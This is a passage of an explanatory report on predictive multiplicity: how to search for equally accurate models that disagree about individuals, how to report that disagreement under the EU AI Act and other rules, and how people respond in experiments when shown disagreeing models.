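2. Build trees question by question. For each unfinished tree, add up the errors in its finished leaves and the leaf penalties, and assume that the remaining part will make no avoidable errors.
3. If even this optimistic total is above the threshold, discard the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it.
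4. Join the left and right branches whose combined score is within the threshold, and store the resulting trees.

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree has three leaves and a 20% error rate. Its score is 0.23, and a threshold 5% higher is 0.2415. An unfinished tree with four leaves that already misclassifies 21% of people scores at least 0.25, so the algorithm can drop it without examining the larger trees that begin the same way. Some errors are unavoidable because people with identical recorded facts had different outcomes. Xin and colleagues include these errors in the optimistic total, which lets the algorithm discard more trees.

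The remaining set may still be enormous. Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees for COMPAS with a small leaf penalty and a threshold 15% above the best score. A developer can sample from such a set instead of examining every tree.

Newer algorithms have made the search much faster. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimistic total with a quick estimate of how well each branch could turn out. The estimate is sometimes too pessimistic, so PRAXIS can miss good trees, but it found more than 98% of them on average on every dataset where an exact algorithm also finished. PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds on COMPAS, compared with 65 seconds for TreeFARMS. On a credit dataset with 30,000 people and 225 yes-or-no features, it took 26 seconds, while the only exact algorithm to finish took 18 hours.

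These algorithms need yes-or-no features, so a developer has to convert age or income into questions such as "over 45?" before the search begins. The search is then exact only for the chosen cut-offs. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) shows that a coarse conversion can miss many good trees and some of the people with conflicting predictions. Its algorithm considers every possible cut-off. On Adult, the income dataset, the exact version took about 39 hours and a close approximation about five minutes. A developer can also start with a few cut-offs and keep adding more. As cut-offs were added in the paper's tests, the list of important features settled before the number of people with conflicting predictions did.

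### What retraining misses

Retraining is the easiest method, and two studies have compared it with a full search on COMPAS data. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear models and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, far below the 44% and 17% from their exact search. Frohnapfel and colleagues came much closer to the full search with 500 retrained decision trees, which had an ambiguity of 43.5%, compared with 52.0% for the more than two million trees that TreeFARMS listed.

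| | Marx and colleagues | Frohnapfel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Linear classifiers | Small decision trees |
| Changes between training runs | Strength of two penalties on the weights | Training sample, tree depth, splitting rule and random seed |
| Tolerance | 1 percentage point of error | 0.05 in a score that combines accuracy with a leaf penalty |
| Ambiguity from full search | 44% | 52.0% |
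| Ambiguity from retraining | 10% | 43.5% |

The results differ partly because the two studies varied different things between training runs. Marx and colleagues trained every model on the same data and varied only how strongly training penalized large weights, so the models were probably similar. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained each tree on a different sample of the training data and also varied several settings.

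The fitting procedure also affects which competing models a search finds. Marx and colleagues retrained with logistic regression, which minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate. It is therefore unlikely to produce a model that has a low error rate but does badly on the substitute. The integer programs work with the error rate directly, so they can find such models. They can also fit a separate classifier for each person to reverse that person's prediction, which ordinary training is not designed to do.

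The studies also differ in how much accuracy a competing model may lose. In the tree comparison, the three-leaf baseline was 65.4% accurate, and a three-leaf tree could count as competing with an accuracy of only 60.4%. Marx and colleagues allowed a loss of only one point. The wider tolerance makes it easier for ordinary retraining to produce competing trees that disagree.

Neither study tested these explanations separately, for example by retraining linear models on varied samples, so the size of each effect is unknown. A developer therefore can't correct an ambiguity figure for another model class using the 84% of full ambiguity that the retrained trees recovered.

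Xin and colleagues judged retraining much more harshly. They compared TreeFARMS with four ways of generating trees, three of which train on many subsets of the data, and concluded that the four methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the good trees. On one small dataset, TreeFARMS listed about 10⁸ trees, while the other methods found at most about 20,000 distinct trees, most of which were not good enough to count.

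This is consistent with the result of Frohnapfel and colleagues, who counted people, whereas Xin and colleagues counted trees. Five hundred trees are about 0.025% of two million, but many of the two million probably make nearly the same predictions. A small, varied sample of trees can therefore identify most of the people who receive conflicting predictions. A developer looking for a tree with a rare property, such as an unusual set of features, has more reason to want the full list.

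Retraining is less reliable for measuring how evenly the models split. A partial search can only understate ordinary ambiguity, but it can overstate or understate the share of people with a high conflict ratio. In the COMPAS comparison, retraining tended to understate this share too.

### Varying the training data as well as the settings

Frohnapfel and colleagues used the artificial dataset described earlier, in which half of the cases have evenly mixed outcomes, to test how much the training data matter. An ideal search would find models evenly split on that half and agreeing on the rest. They varied the trees' depth, splitting rule and random seed in the same way in every version of the experiment, and changed only the source of the training data between versions.

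When all 10,000 trees used the same 8,000 cases, they behaved similarly even where outcomes were mixed, so the search greatly underestimated disagreement. A tree-building procedure chooses the question that best separates the outcomes in its data, so with the same data it tends to choose the same first questions whatever the seed. Drawing a fresh sample for each tree, as in the version described earlier, avoided this problem.

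In practice, developers can rarely collect thousands of fresh samples, but they can bootstrap, which means drawing cases at random from the training data and putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases then appear several times and others not at all. Frohnapfel and colleagues drew 800 cases this way for each tree. With only 200 trees, they came close to the correct answer, falling short mainly in identifying the most evenly split cases.

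They then predicted employment from United States census data on about 1.8 million people in California, with 253 trees for each method. Training every tree on the same 7,000 people again revealed the least disagreement, and randomly leaving out one of the 13 features revealed only a little more. Adding small random errors to the features, bootstrapping, and drawing 7,000 new people for each tree all revealed considerably more disagreement, largely about the same individuals.

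Bootstrapping found more people with a conflict ratio above 0.4 than fresh samples did, but some of the additional conflict may come from smaller training samples. The bootstrapped trees used 2,800 or 4,200 draws, while the trees with fresh samples used 7,000 people, and trees trained on less data vary more. A developer can limit this effect by making each bootstrap sample as large as the original training set.

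The tolerance of ten percentage points in both experiments raises a similar doubt. In the artificial data, no model's expected accuracy can be much above 75%, because half of the outcomes are unpredictable. The best tree scored 78.2%, probably partly through luck because it was chosen from thousands, and trees scoring as low as 68.2% still counted as competing. At a tolerance of one or two points, a developer would discard many of the trees trained on small samples, and the rest might disagree less. Frohnapfel and colleagues used their stricter two-point tolerance only for neural networks and boosted trees, so it is still uncertain how much bootstrapping single decision trees helps at a realistic tolerance.

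### Automated model-building packages

Many developers use software that trains dozens of models with different algorithms and settings and then returns the best one. The rejected models are a ready-made set of alternatives. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. They gave each package up to two hours for each of four splits of the data.

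AutoGluon produced more competing models than H2O, but many of them made similar predictions, so a large number of competing models doesn't show that a search was thorough. H2O's models had higher ambiguity and discrepancy at every tolerance from 1% to 25% of the best score. Woźnica and colleagues had limited H2O to 20 models because larger runs exhausted the computer's memory, but the limit probably doesn't explain the higher ambiguity, since additional models tend to add conflicting predictions. A provider could therefore report less disagreement on the same data by choosing AutoGluon over H2O, so a report should name the package and describe the models it produced.

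A package that looks only for the best model may also spend little time on models just within the tolerance. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for these models across several model classes at once. After each training run, the algorithm predicts how well untried combinations of model class and settings would perform, and how uncertain each prediction is. It then trains the combination whose result should help most in determining which others are within the tolerance. The tolerance is relative to the best model, which is unknown at the start, so the algorithm looks for that model at the same time. On nine datasets, it matched or outperformed random sampling and other methods.

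Ewald and colleagues also found that disagreement across several model classes can differ from disagreement within one. But their method holds the training data fixed, so it would miss much of the disagreement that Frohnapfel and colleagues found by varying the data. A developer could combine the two approaches by first finding good settings and then retraining the models with those settings on bootstrap samples.

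### Prompts and fine-tuning in language models

A developer who uses a language model as a classifier may never train it but still has to choose the wording of the prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term prompt multiplicity for prompts that give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Ganesh (2025), in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, reports more than 50% inconsistency on several tests of factual accuracy, although overall accuracy was stable. Later models may be more consistent, so developers should test the model they intend to deploy.

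Running the same prompt several times is not an adequate substitute for trying different prompts. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) describes running each prompt three times with some randomness in the output. For the larger models, chance-corrected agreement between runs was typically above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of prompt had a more visible effect, and prompts that called for an answer in ordinary language were more accurate on average than those that called for an abbreviated code. The developer should therefore treat each prompt as a separate model and discard those whose accuracy is outside the tolerance.

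Fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a particular task, is another source of conflict. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two versions of a model, fine-tuned from different seeds, that are both 60% accurate but give the same prediction in only 20% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy for a yes-or-no task. In tests on standard language tasks, individual predictions also varied significantly between seeds.

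### A search procedure and its limits

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Choose the performance measure, the tolerance and the model classes before the search, so that the results can't influence them. Set aside some cases for selecting the baseline and the competing models, and others for counting conflicts.
2. If the model is linear or a small decision tree, run an exact or near-exact search.
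3. For any other model, train about 200 versions. Give each a new bootstrap sample and a new seed, and vary the settings, the features and the handling of missing data within defensible limits. For a language model, vary the prompt too.
4. Discard the versions outside the tolerance, and record how many remain.
5. Plot ambiguity against the number of models. When the curve levels off, add a new source of variation, such as another model class, and check whether it rises again.
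6. Run a directed search for people whose cases are especially serious, even if all the models agree about them.
7. Keep the competing models, so that the deployer can calculate a conflict ratio for each new applicant.

Two hundred models are enough to estimate reasonably well how the models split over one person, with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that a small set is often enough if both the data and the settings vary.

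Training takes most of the computing time. If one model takes 30 seconds to train, 200 take 100 minutes. If one takes six hours, 200 take 50 days on a single machine, or one day on 50 machines. A developer whose model takes that long might train only 10 or 20 versions and accept rougher estimates. Varying the prompt requires no training, but every prompt adds another run over the test cases. Using the stored models also requires continuing computation, since 200 models must make 200 predictions for each new applicant, which is trivial for small models but demanding for large ones.

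When a search finds a conflict, the developer can point to a specific competing model that decides the case differently. Finding no conflict is much weaker evidence. Suppose all 200 models agree about an applicant. If 1.5% of the models that the procedure produces would decide the case differently, the chance that none of the 200 does so is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. Agreement among 200 models therefore can't rule out a disagreement rate of about 1%, and a single disagreeing model is enough for the applicant to count towards ambiguity.

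This calculation covers only models that the procedure can produce. Training another 1,000 linear models with different penalties might not have revealed the conflicts that Marx and colleagues found by exact search. They conclude that retraining can detect disagreement but should not be used to certify that there is none. A developer who finds 10% ambiguity by retraining should report it as "at least 10%". A completed exact search can rule out conflict, but only for the model class, tolerance and coding of the data that it covers. Even if a bank proves that no competing linear model would reverse an applicant's rejection, an equally accurate decision tree might still do so.

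## Reporting disagreement to deployers, auditors and regulators

When a search for competing models is complete, the provider holds a set of stored models and a grid of their predictions. It then has to decide how much of this to disclose, and to whom. A hospital choosing between two products may need only a percentage, while an auditor investigating a complaint may need the models themselves. From the least disclosure to the most, a provider can:

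1. state one figure for the dataset, such as ambiguity, beside the test error;
2. show how that figure changes with the tolerance and differs between groups;
3. supply a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new person;
4. hand over a record of all the models it tried and its reason for choosing one;
5. give access to the stored alternatives.

### Figures about a whole dataset

The first option adds one line to a document that deployers already receive, such as "Test error 18%; ambiguity at least 14% at a tolerance of 0.75 percentage points." The deployer shouldn't add the two figures, because the same person can count towards both.

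A deployer can use this line when deciding whether to buy the system, and a regulator responsible for hundreds of systems can use it to decide which to inspect first. Comparing two providers' figures is harder, since one may be higher only because that provider allowed a wider tolerance or searched more thoroughly. The figure also doesn't show how to reduce the disagreement. Marx and colleagues point out that if the baseline is already the most accurate model in its class, the provider can avoid the disagreement only by changing the data, the model class or the constraints on the model. A deployer that sees a high figure can ask whether the provider tried any of these changes.

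The second option, reporting the whole curve, lets recipients apply their own tolerance. Suppose a provider reports ambiguity at a tolerance of one percentage point, but a hospital would never accept ten additional errors per 1,000 patients. With the whole curve, the hospital can read off the ambiguity at 0.2 points.

Breaking disagreement down by group can prompt action before deployment. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) proposes an audit of patient subgroups for the teams that oversee a hospital's models. The audit needs only a validation dataset with known outcomes, which hospitals already collect for routine monitoring, and it runs quickly on an ordinary workstation. The developer names the subgroups beforehand and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, testing 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level would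 produce about one false alarm on average. If the audit gives a subgroup high priority, the hospital can collect more data, apply an interim statistical adjustment, or restrict the model's use until it has investigated further.

The audit's vulnerability score ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the framework calls for a new audit at each site. A provider's central figure may be a poor guide for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the provider's data. If the difference is slight, however, the hospital may not need a new search for competing models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (ICML 2026) reports that a set of competing models remains valid when the data shift slightly, so the hospital could run the provider's stored models on its own patients and count the conflicts.

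### A conflict ratio for each new person

Dataset figures describe past cases, but a deployer has to decide new ones. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore recommend that providers supply a tool that measures conflict between models for every affected person. The deployer would store a small number of competing models with the deployed one. When an application arrives, the tool would run all of them on it and return the conflict ratio. It should also show whether the deployed model is in the majority. The deployer can then judge whether the system is reliable enough for this person, ask for more documents, or pass the case to staff.

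The number of stored models affects both the cost and the quality of the answer. A group large enough for Banerjee and colleagues' review task may still give only a rough estimate of how evenly the full set of competing models splits. If 30% of the full set would reverse a decision, a random sample of ten has a 15% chance of including at most one model that would. Two deployers with different sets of ten could easily get different conflict ratios for the same applicant. A provider can avoid this by giving every deployer of a given version the same models, and it should state how many there are.

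By contrast, the audit in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* is meant for governance teams, not for use at the patient's bedside. That restriction makes sense for a subgroup score, which provides little information about any one member of the subgroup. The case for restricting the conflict ratio in the same way is weaker, because that ratio concerns one person.

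A deployer may refuse the tool because it creates evidence that could be used against the deployer. If a bank sees that 48% of equally accurate models would have accepted an applicant and still rejects them, it has a record that the applicant could use in a complaint. The decision would be just as arbitrary without the tool, but nobody would know that the models disagreed.

### Selection records, plans fixed in advance and dated versions

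A selection record lists every model the provider trained, with its date, data, settings, random seed and performance, and explains why the provider deployed the one it did. An auditor can use it to check whether the deployed model came first on the stated criterion, or whether a rejected model of similar accuracy treated some group better. The record also shows how widely the provider searched. If the provider trained 200 models but changed only the seed, the auditor can give less weight to a low ambiguity figure.

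*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosing only the chosen model may not reveal that a provider chose it to serve its own interests. A full record of the runs is better, but a provider that writes it afterwards can leave out inconvenient ones.

Pre-registration, or fixing the plan in advance, makes this harder. Before training, the provider writes down the model classes, the treatment of the data, the range of settings, the number of runs, the tolerance and the rule for choosing the final model. It deposits a dated copy with an auditor or regulator. After training, an auditor with the data and code can check whether the deployed model came from the planned search.

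A more specific plan achieves more because it leaves fewer choices for later. For example, "Train 240 models with seeds 1 to 240 and deploy the one with the lowest validation error" leaves only a rule for ties to choose afterwards, whereas "Train several models and deploy the most suitable" doesn't fix the number of models, the seeds or the selection criterion.

Drug trials in the United States already follow a statistical analysis plan fixed in advance. Chou and colleagues consider such plans cheap and simple for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a court case. They are more doubtful about plans for products in continuous use, because developers keep redesigning these products and may even change the outcome the model predicts. A provider could still fix a new plan for each major version and record any departure from it with a date and a reason. This would be weaker than a binding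 plan, but an auditor could see which decisions came after the provider had looked at the results.

Chou and colleagues recommend dated model versions for products in continuous use. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant in March using version 4.1, and the applicant contests the decision in June, when the bank is using version 4.2. The bank needs version 4.1 to examine the decision it made, because rerunning the application through version 4.2 would only show what a different model would decide. Keeping the old version also prevents the bank from building a more convenient model after the dispute begins and using it to judge the case.

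For this to work, the bank has to keep the model file, the code that prepared the applicant's data, the cut-off in force at the time and the competing models from that version. Without the competing models, nobody can work out the applicant's conflict ratio as it stood in March.

### Access to the stored alternatives

An auditor with access to the competing models can check the provider's summary instead of relying on it. It can recalculate the figures, apply a stricter tolerance, test groups that the provider left out, and run the models on the records of people who have complained. It can also check whether 200 supposedly different models are near copies of one another.

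According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, if an attack compromises one model, a deployer with a large and varied set of accurate models can switch to another without retraining.

Access to stored models can't make up for a poor search, since the auditor sees only the models the provider found. An auditor with the training data and code can train its own models, which Frohnapfel and colleagues think may be feasible during an audit.

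### A sample report

The table below is a report on an imaginary credit model. It contains the figures from the first two options and lists where to find the rest.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Consumer loan default model, version 4.1, in use from 14 September 2026 |
| Test error | 18.0% of 10,000 past applicants |
| Tolerance | 0.75 percentage points of error, from a 95% confidence interval on 10,000 separate selection cases |
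| Search | 240 models (boosted trees and logistic regression), each with a new bootstrap sample and seed, and with varied settings and treatment of missing income; 200 were within the tolerance, including the deployed model |
| Ambiguity | At least 14% |
| Ambiguity at smaller tolerances | At least 6% at 0.25 points; at least 11% at 0.50 points |
| Ambiguity by age | Under 25: at least 24% (of 1,000 people); 25 to 64: at least 13% (of 7,500); 65 and over: at least 12% (of 1,500) |
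| Discrepancy | At least 6% |
| Nearly even splits | An estimated 3% of applicants have a conflict ratio above 0.4 |
| Reason for the choice | Lowest error on the selection cases, under a plan dated 1 June 2026 |
| Not covered | Neural networks; applicants with no credit history; errors that all the models share |
| Next steps | Collect more data on applicants under 25 before version 4.2 |
| On request | Conflict ratio for any new applicant (deployers); selection record and all 200 models (auditors) |

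A bank that receives 2,000 applications a month can expect the models to split nearly evenly on about 60 of them, and can plan its staffing accordingly. It can also see that the choice of model matters almost twice as often for applicants under 25 as for older ones, and may decide to keep a person involved in decisions about the younger group until the next version.

The search has the longest entry because the other figures depend on it. The 3% is not reported as "at least 3%" because a wider search could raise or lower it.

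### Whether the EU AI Act calls for figures about individuals

Two of the documents that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems could include measures of disagreement. These systems include credit scoring and software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The provider must complete the first document, the technical documentation, before the system goes on the market. According to the Commission's *Article 11* page, this document is for national authorities and the notified bodies that assess compliance, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. The second document, the instructions for use, goes to deployers under Article 13.

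Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that these documents should cover individuals as well as datasets. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't define accuracy. When the Commission asked for technical standards, it explained the term as a system's capability to perform its task, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy.
2. Annex IV and Article 13 refer to accuracy or performance for specific persons, so a figure for the whole dataset is not enough.
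3. The Act doesn't say which persons to examine, and a provider may not know on whom a deployer will use the system. The provider should therefore use a method that works for everyone affected.
4. If equally accurate models disagree sharply about someone, they can't predict that person's case reliably. The conflict ratio therefore measures performance for one person.

The argument rests on the Act's wording, context and purpose. There is no case law to test it against, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

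The second step is weaker than it looks because Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out important words from both quotations. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, and its *Annex IV* page both say "specific persons or groups of persons". Under the full wording, a provider that reports accuracy separately for each age group seems to meet the requirement, because "or" makes groups an alternative to persons.

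Frohnapfel and colleagues could reply that legislators would not have mentioned "specific persons" if figures for groups were always enough. That is a fair point about the wording, but the phrase may mean particular kinds of people, such as patients with a certain condition. Both provisions concern the persons on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and before a sale a provider can usually describe those people only by their characteristics.

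Article 13 requires this information only "when appropriate", and Annex IV requires its contents "as applicable to the relevant AI system". Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page doesn't mention performance for individuals.

The fourth step holds only when the conflict ratio is high. If a person's ratio is 0.4, at least 40% of the competing models are wrong about that person, whatever the outcome turns out to be. A high ratio is therefore evidence of poor performance, but a low ratio isn't evidence of good performance, because all the models may be making the same mistake. A provider that reported the ratio as a person's "level of accuracy" would mislead the deployer about everyone with a low ratio.

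The Act permits providers to report conflict ratios and gives them some reason to, but it is hard to read it as requiring them to. Frohnapfel and colleagues write in some places that the Act requires providers to report on individuals, and in others that conflict ratios are one possible way to comply. The second claim is much easier to defend. They also acknowledge that a tool for checking each person goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers.

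Other parts of the same texts support the simpler options more firmly. The words "groups of persons" fit a breakdown of ambiguity by group better than a tool for individuals. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the system's limitations of performance, any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect its accuracy, and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret its output. The provider in the sample report found an ambiguity of 24% among applicants under 25 and would struggle to argue that this is not a limitation. A provider that never trained a second model has no such figure to report, but a regulator could argue that disagreement between models is foreseeable even to a provider that hasn't looked for it.

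Annex IV also comes close to requiring a selection record. It requires the key design choices and their rationale, decisions about trade-offs, test logs, dated and signed test reports, and the system's relation to earlier versions. But it doesn't expressly require the provider to list the models it rejected or to keep old versions in working order, so a provider could satisfy the wording with documents about the final model alone.

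### Application dates and unfinished standards

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, providers have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses such as credit and recruitment. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. When Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, the first high-risk rules were due in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, says that delayed standards, among other things, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

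The law presumes that a system conforming to these harmonised standards meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers providers' internal quality management. According to the European Parliament briefing, the rest were still in development at that date. A provider that wants to report disagreement under the Act therefore has no harmonised standard on accuracy to follow, and must choose its own measure, tolerance and search.

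Standards bodies or the Commission could close this gap. The standards bodies plan to replace an existing international specification for assessing classification models, and the new version could set a common search procedure. The Commission can amend Annex IV in response to technical progress. It must also produce a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones. If that form has no space for disagreement between models, many smaller providers will probably not report it.

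### Documentation rules in other settings

Chou and colleagues surveyed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, as well as 11 court rulings. The settings included consumer credit, hiring, insurance, bail decisions and the internal models that banks use to rate loan risk. All of these settings require some documentation. In most, regulators or courts may also ask to test the model and may request or order disclosure of training data or code. None requires a provider to commit to a selection plan in advance.

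The survey classified rules by the access they give outsiders, not by the figures they require, so it doesn't show whether banks' model-risk reports or published model documentation already include measures of disagreement. It does suggest that many supervisors could look for disagreement without new legislation. A supervisor that can obtain a lender's data and code can retrain the model 200 times and count the conflicts itself.

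### The costs of disclosure

A low figure from a weak search can be worse than no figure, because it gives people a reason to stop asking questions. If a regulator approved only systems with an ambiguity below 15%, the rule would reward providers for searching less thoroughly. In the COMPAS results of Marx and colleagues, retraining gave an ambiguity of 10% and exact search gave 44%, so a provider that retrained would pass and one that searched exactly would fail, even if both intended to deploy the same model.

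A regulator could reduce this problem by prescribing the search, or by having one auditor run the same search on every system. It could also set no pass mark and use the figure only to decide where to look more closely. This would fit the view of Frohnapfel and colleagues that disagreement is inherent in training models rather than a failure by the provider.

The amount of computing required depends on how often the provider must repeat the work. Updating a model every three months means four searches a year, so a smaller provider whose model takes hours to train might reasonably run a full search only for major versions. The tool for individuals requires more computing for each new applicant.

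Trade secrecy is a weak objection to reporting an ambiguity figure, which reveals almost nothing about how a model works. It is a stronger objection to disclosing a selection record, which shows the features and methods the provider tried and abandoned and could save a competitor months of work. It is also a stronger objection to sharing the stored alternative models, which are close to finished products. A provider can limit the risk by giving ambiguity figures to all deployers and showing the record and the models only to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Deployers then have to rely on the auditor's conclusions, but that is still better than having only the provider's word.

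Disclosing more models can also compromise the privacy of people in the training data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds that each additional near-optimal model gives an attacker more information about that data. For example, a model may make unusually confident predictions about people whose records it was trained on. An attacker who can compare many models, each trained on a different sample, has more chances to notice this and infer that a particular person's loan or medical record was used in training.

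The leak grows with the diversity of the models, so it is difficult to prevent by choosing them differently. A set of near copies would expose less but would miss most of the disagreement that the provider is supposed to report. Controlling access is more promising. The provider can let an auditor run its analysis on the provider's own computers and take away only the totals. For the individual tool, the provider can host the models and return only a conflict ratio, so deployers never hold the model files. This reduces the exposure, but someone who can submit thousands of invented applicants may still learn something from the answers. Hosting also lets the provider see the details of every applicant the deployer checks.

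## Telling the people affected and the people who act on the predictions

When equally accurate models disagree about a loan application, a refused applicant wants to know whether the refusal is worth contesting, and the loan officer must decide how far to rely on the prediction. The lender could tell either of them only that the models disagree. It could also say how evenly the models split, or what a dissenting model predicts and why.

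| What the person learns | Use to a caseworker or doctor | Use to an affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree about this case | A reason to read the file again | A ground for requesting a review |
| How evenly they split, and which side the deployed model is on | Helps decide which files need the most time | Shows how easily the decision could have gone the other way |
| What a dissenting model predicts, and why | An argument to check against the file | An argument to use in an appeal |

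Several experiments have tested how people use information about disagreement between models to make decisions, mostly with volunteers who had no professional training in the task. There is less evidence about the people affected by the decisions.

### Showing staff a dissenting model

Fake hotel reviews are hard to spot, so they make a good test of how people treat advice they can't verify. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide which of 20 reviews were genuine and which came from paid writers who had never stayed at the hotel. Everyone saw a model's prediction for each review, and the four groups differed in what came with it:

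- nothing more;
- the words in the review that supported the prediction;
- those words, plus the opposite prediction of a second model and the words that supported it;
- the words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

Reingold and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of the first model's wrong predictions that a participant accepted. It was significantly lower among participants who saw a second model disagree than among those who saw only the first model's supporting words (p < 0.001). People who saw words for and against from one model also relied on it more than people who saw two models (p = 0.009), so the additional reading doesn't explain the difference. Trust in the AI was also lowest in the group with two models. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

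Accuracy may have stayed the same because of how Reingold and colleagues chose the reviews. The two models disagreed about all 20, and the first model was right about only 12 (60%). Another 45 people, working without AI, were 61% accurate. Participants who saw the dissenting model agreed with the first model about as often as the unaided people did, so the dissenting model had roughly cancelled the first model's influence. This did no harm in the experiment, because the first model was no better than the participants. But if a dissenting model had the same effect on a doctor whose software is more accurate than the doctor on disputed cases, the doctor would make more mistakes.

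The models were not equally accurate either. Across the whole dataset, the first was right 87% of the time and the second 79%, so the second would not count as a competing model at a tolerance of one or two percentage points. Participants saw it described only as "another model", so they had no reason to give it less weight.

### Panels of equally accurate models

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used equally accurate models. They trained many decision trees for each of three tasks and kept the 30 to 36 that predicted exactly 35 of 50 test cases correctly. The tasks were to predict a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. In the main study, 260 people made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five trees with short written reasons, and then made a final prediction.

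People with three advisers did better than people with one on the income task (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and on the dating task, but not significantly better on reoffending. Five advisers brought no significant improvement over one on any task. How people responded depended on how the models split. These are the results for reoffending with five models, where participants rated their confidence from 0 to 6:

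| Split of the five models | Conflict ratio | Participants who switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it | Average confidence before and after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 67% | 3.57 → 3.91 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.2 | 38% | 3.61 → 3.62 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.4 | 21% | 3.54 → 3.13 |

Participants therefore gave the majority less weight as the split became more even, which is a sensible way to use a conflict ratio. Their accuracy rose on all three tasks after they saw advice split 4 to 1, but did not change significantly on any task when the split was 3 to 2. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion. But the drop in confidence may have been appropriate, because a bare majority of equally accurate models may not be right much more often than chance, which would leave little to gain from following it.

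More worryingly, unanimous wrong advice often led people to abandon correct answers. In the three-model panels for income, participants whose first answer was correct kept it in 60% of cases when one model dissented from a wrong majority, but in only 21% when all three models were wrong. For reoffending, the figures were 75% and 42%. People therefore seem least likely to correct the AI when all the models are wrong together, which a check for disagreement would also miss.

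### When agreement persuades and disagreement goes unused

Agreement can increase reliance even when it has no bearing on accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable. Everyone saw a language model's overall advice, and half also saw two partial assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial assessments agreed.

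| | Partial assessments hidden | Partial assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: participants accept correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: participants reject wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: participants accept correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: participants reject wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing people that the assessments agreed made them more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong. Showing them a disagreement changed almost nothing.

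The disagreement in this experiment was between parts of one system, and by design it did not indicate whether the advice was right, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. Disagreement between competing models is more informative, because at least one of them must be wrong about the person. Staff who learned this from experience might pay more attention to disagreement than the car buyers did.

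Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the models' separate assessments only when they conflict, which would keep caseworkers from being swayed by seeing the models agree. This might work less well over time, because caseworkers who know that the software flags every conflict will soon take a missing flag to mean that the models agree. The deployer could reduce this risk by training staff with examples in which every model was wrong.

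A deployer could also show staff how the models' risk scores are distributed. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 190 people to estimate apartment rents with the help of a model. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. People who saw a curve gave estimates closer to the model's prediction, whatever the curve's shape. This was true even when the curve had two peaks and the prediction, which was the average, fell between them at a rent the curve showed to be unlikely.

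McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand to test different shapes, but competing models can produce similar ones. If half of the models give a patient a 10% risk and half give 70%, a screen that highlights the average could lead a doctor to settle on 40%, which none of the models predicted. Showing the two clusters without the average would be safer.

Giving reasons for a prediction doesn't reliably help people notice when it is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that different kinds of explanation changed how often people followed a prediction but not how often they were right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 37.0% accurate on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, although their confidence rose. In an experiment by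 Mishra and colleagues, explanations improved decisions about used cars by about three percentage points because people accepted correct advice more often, but people were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

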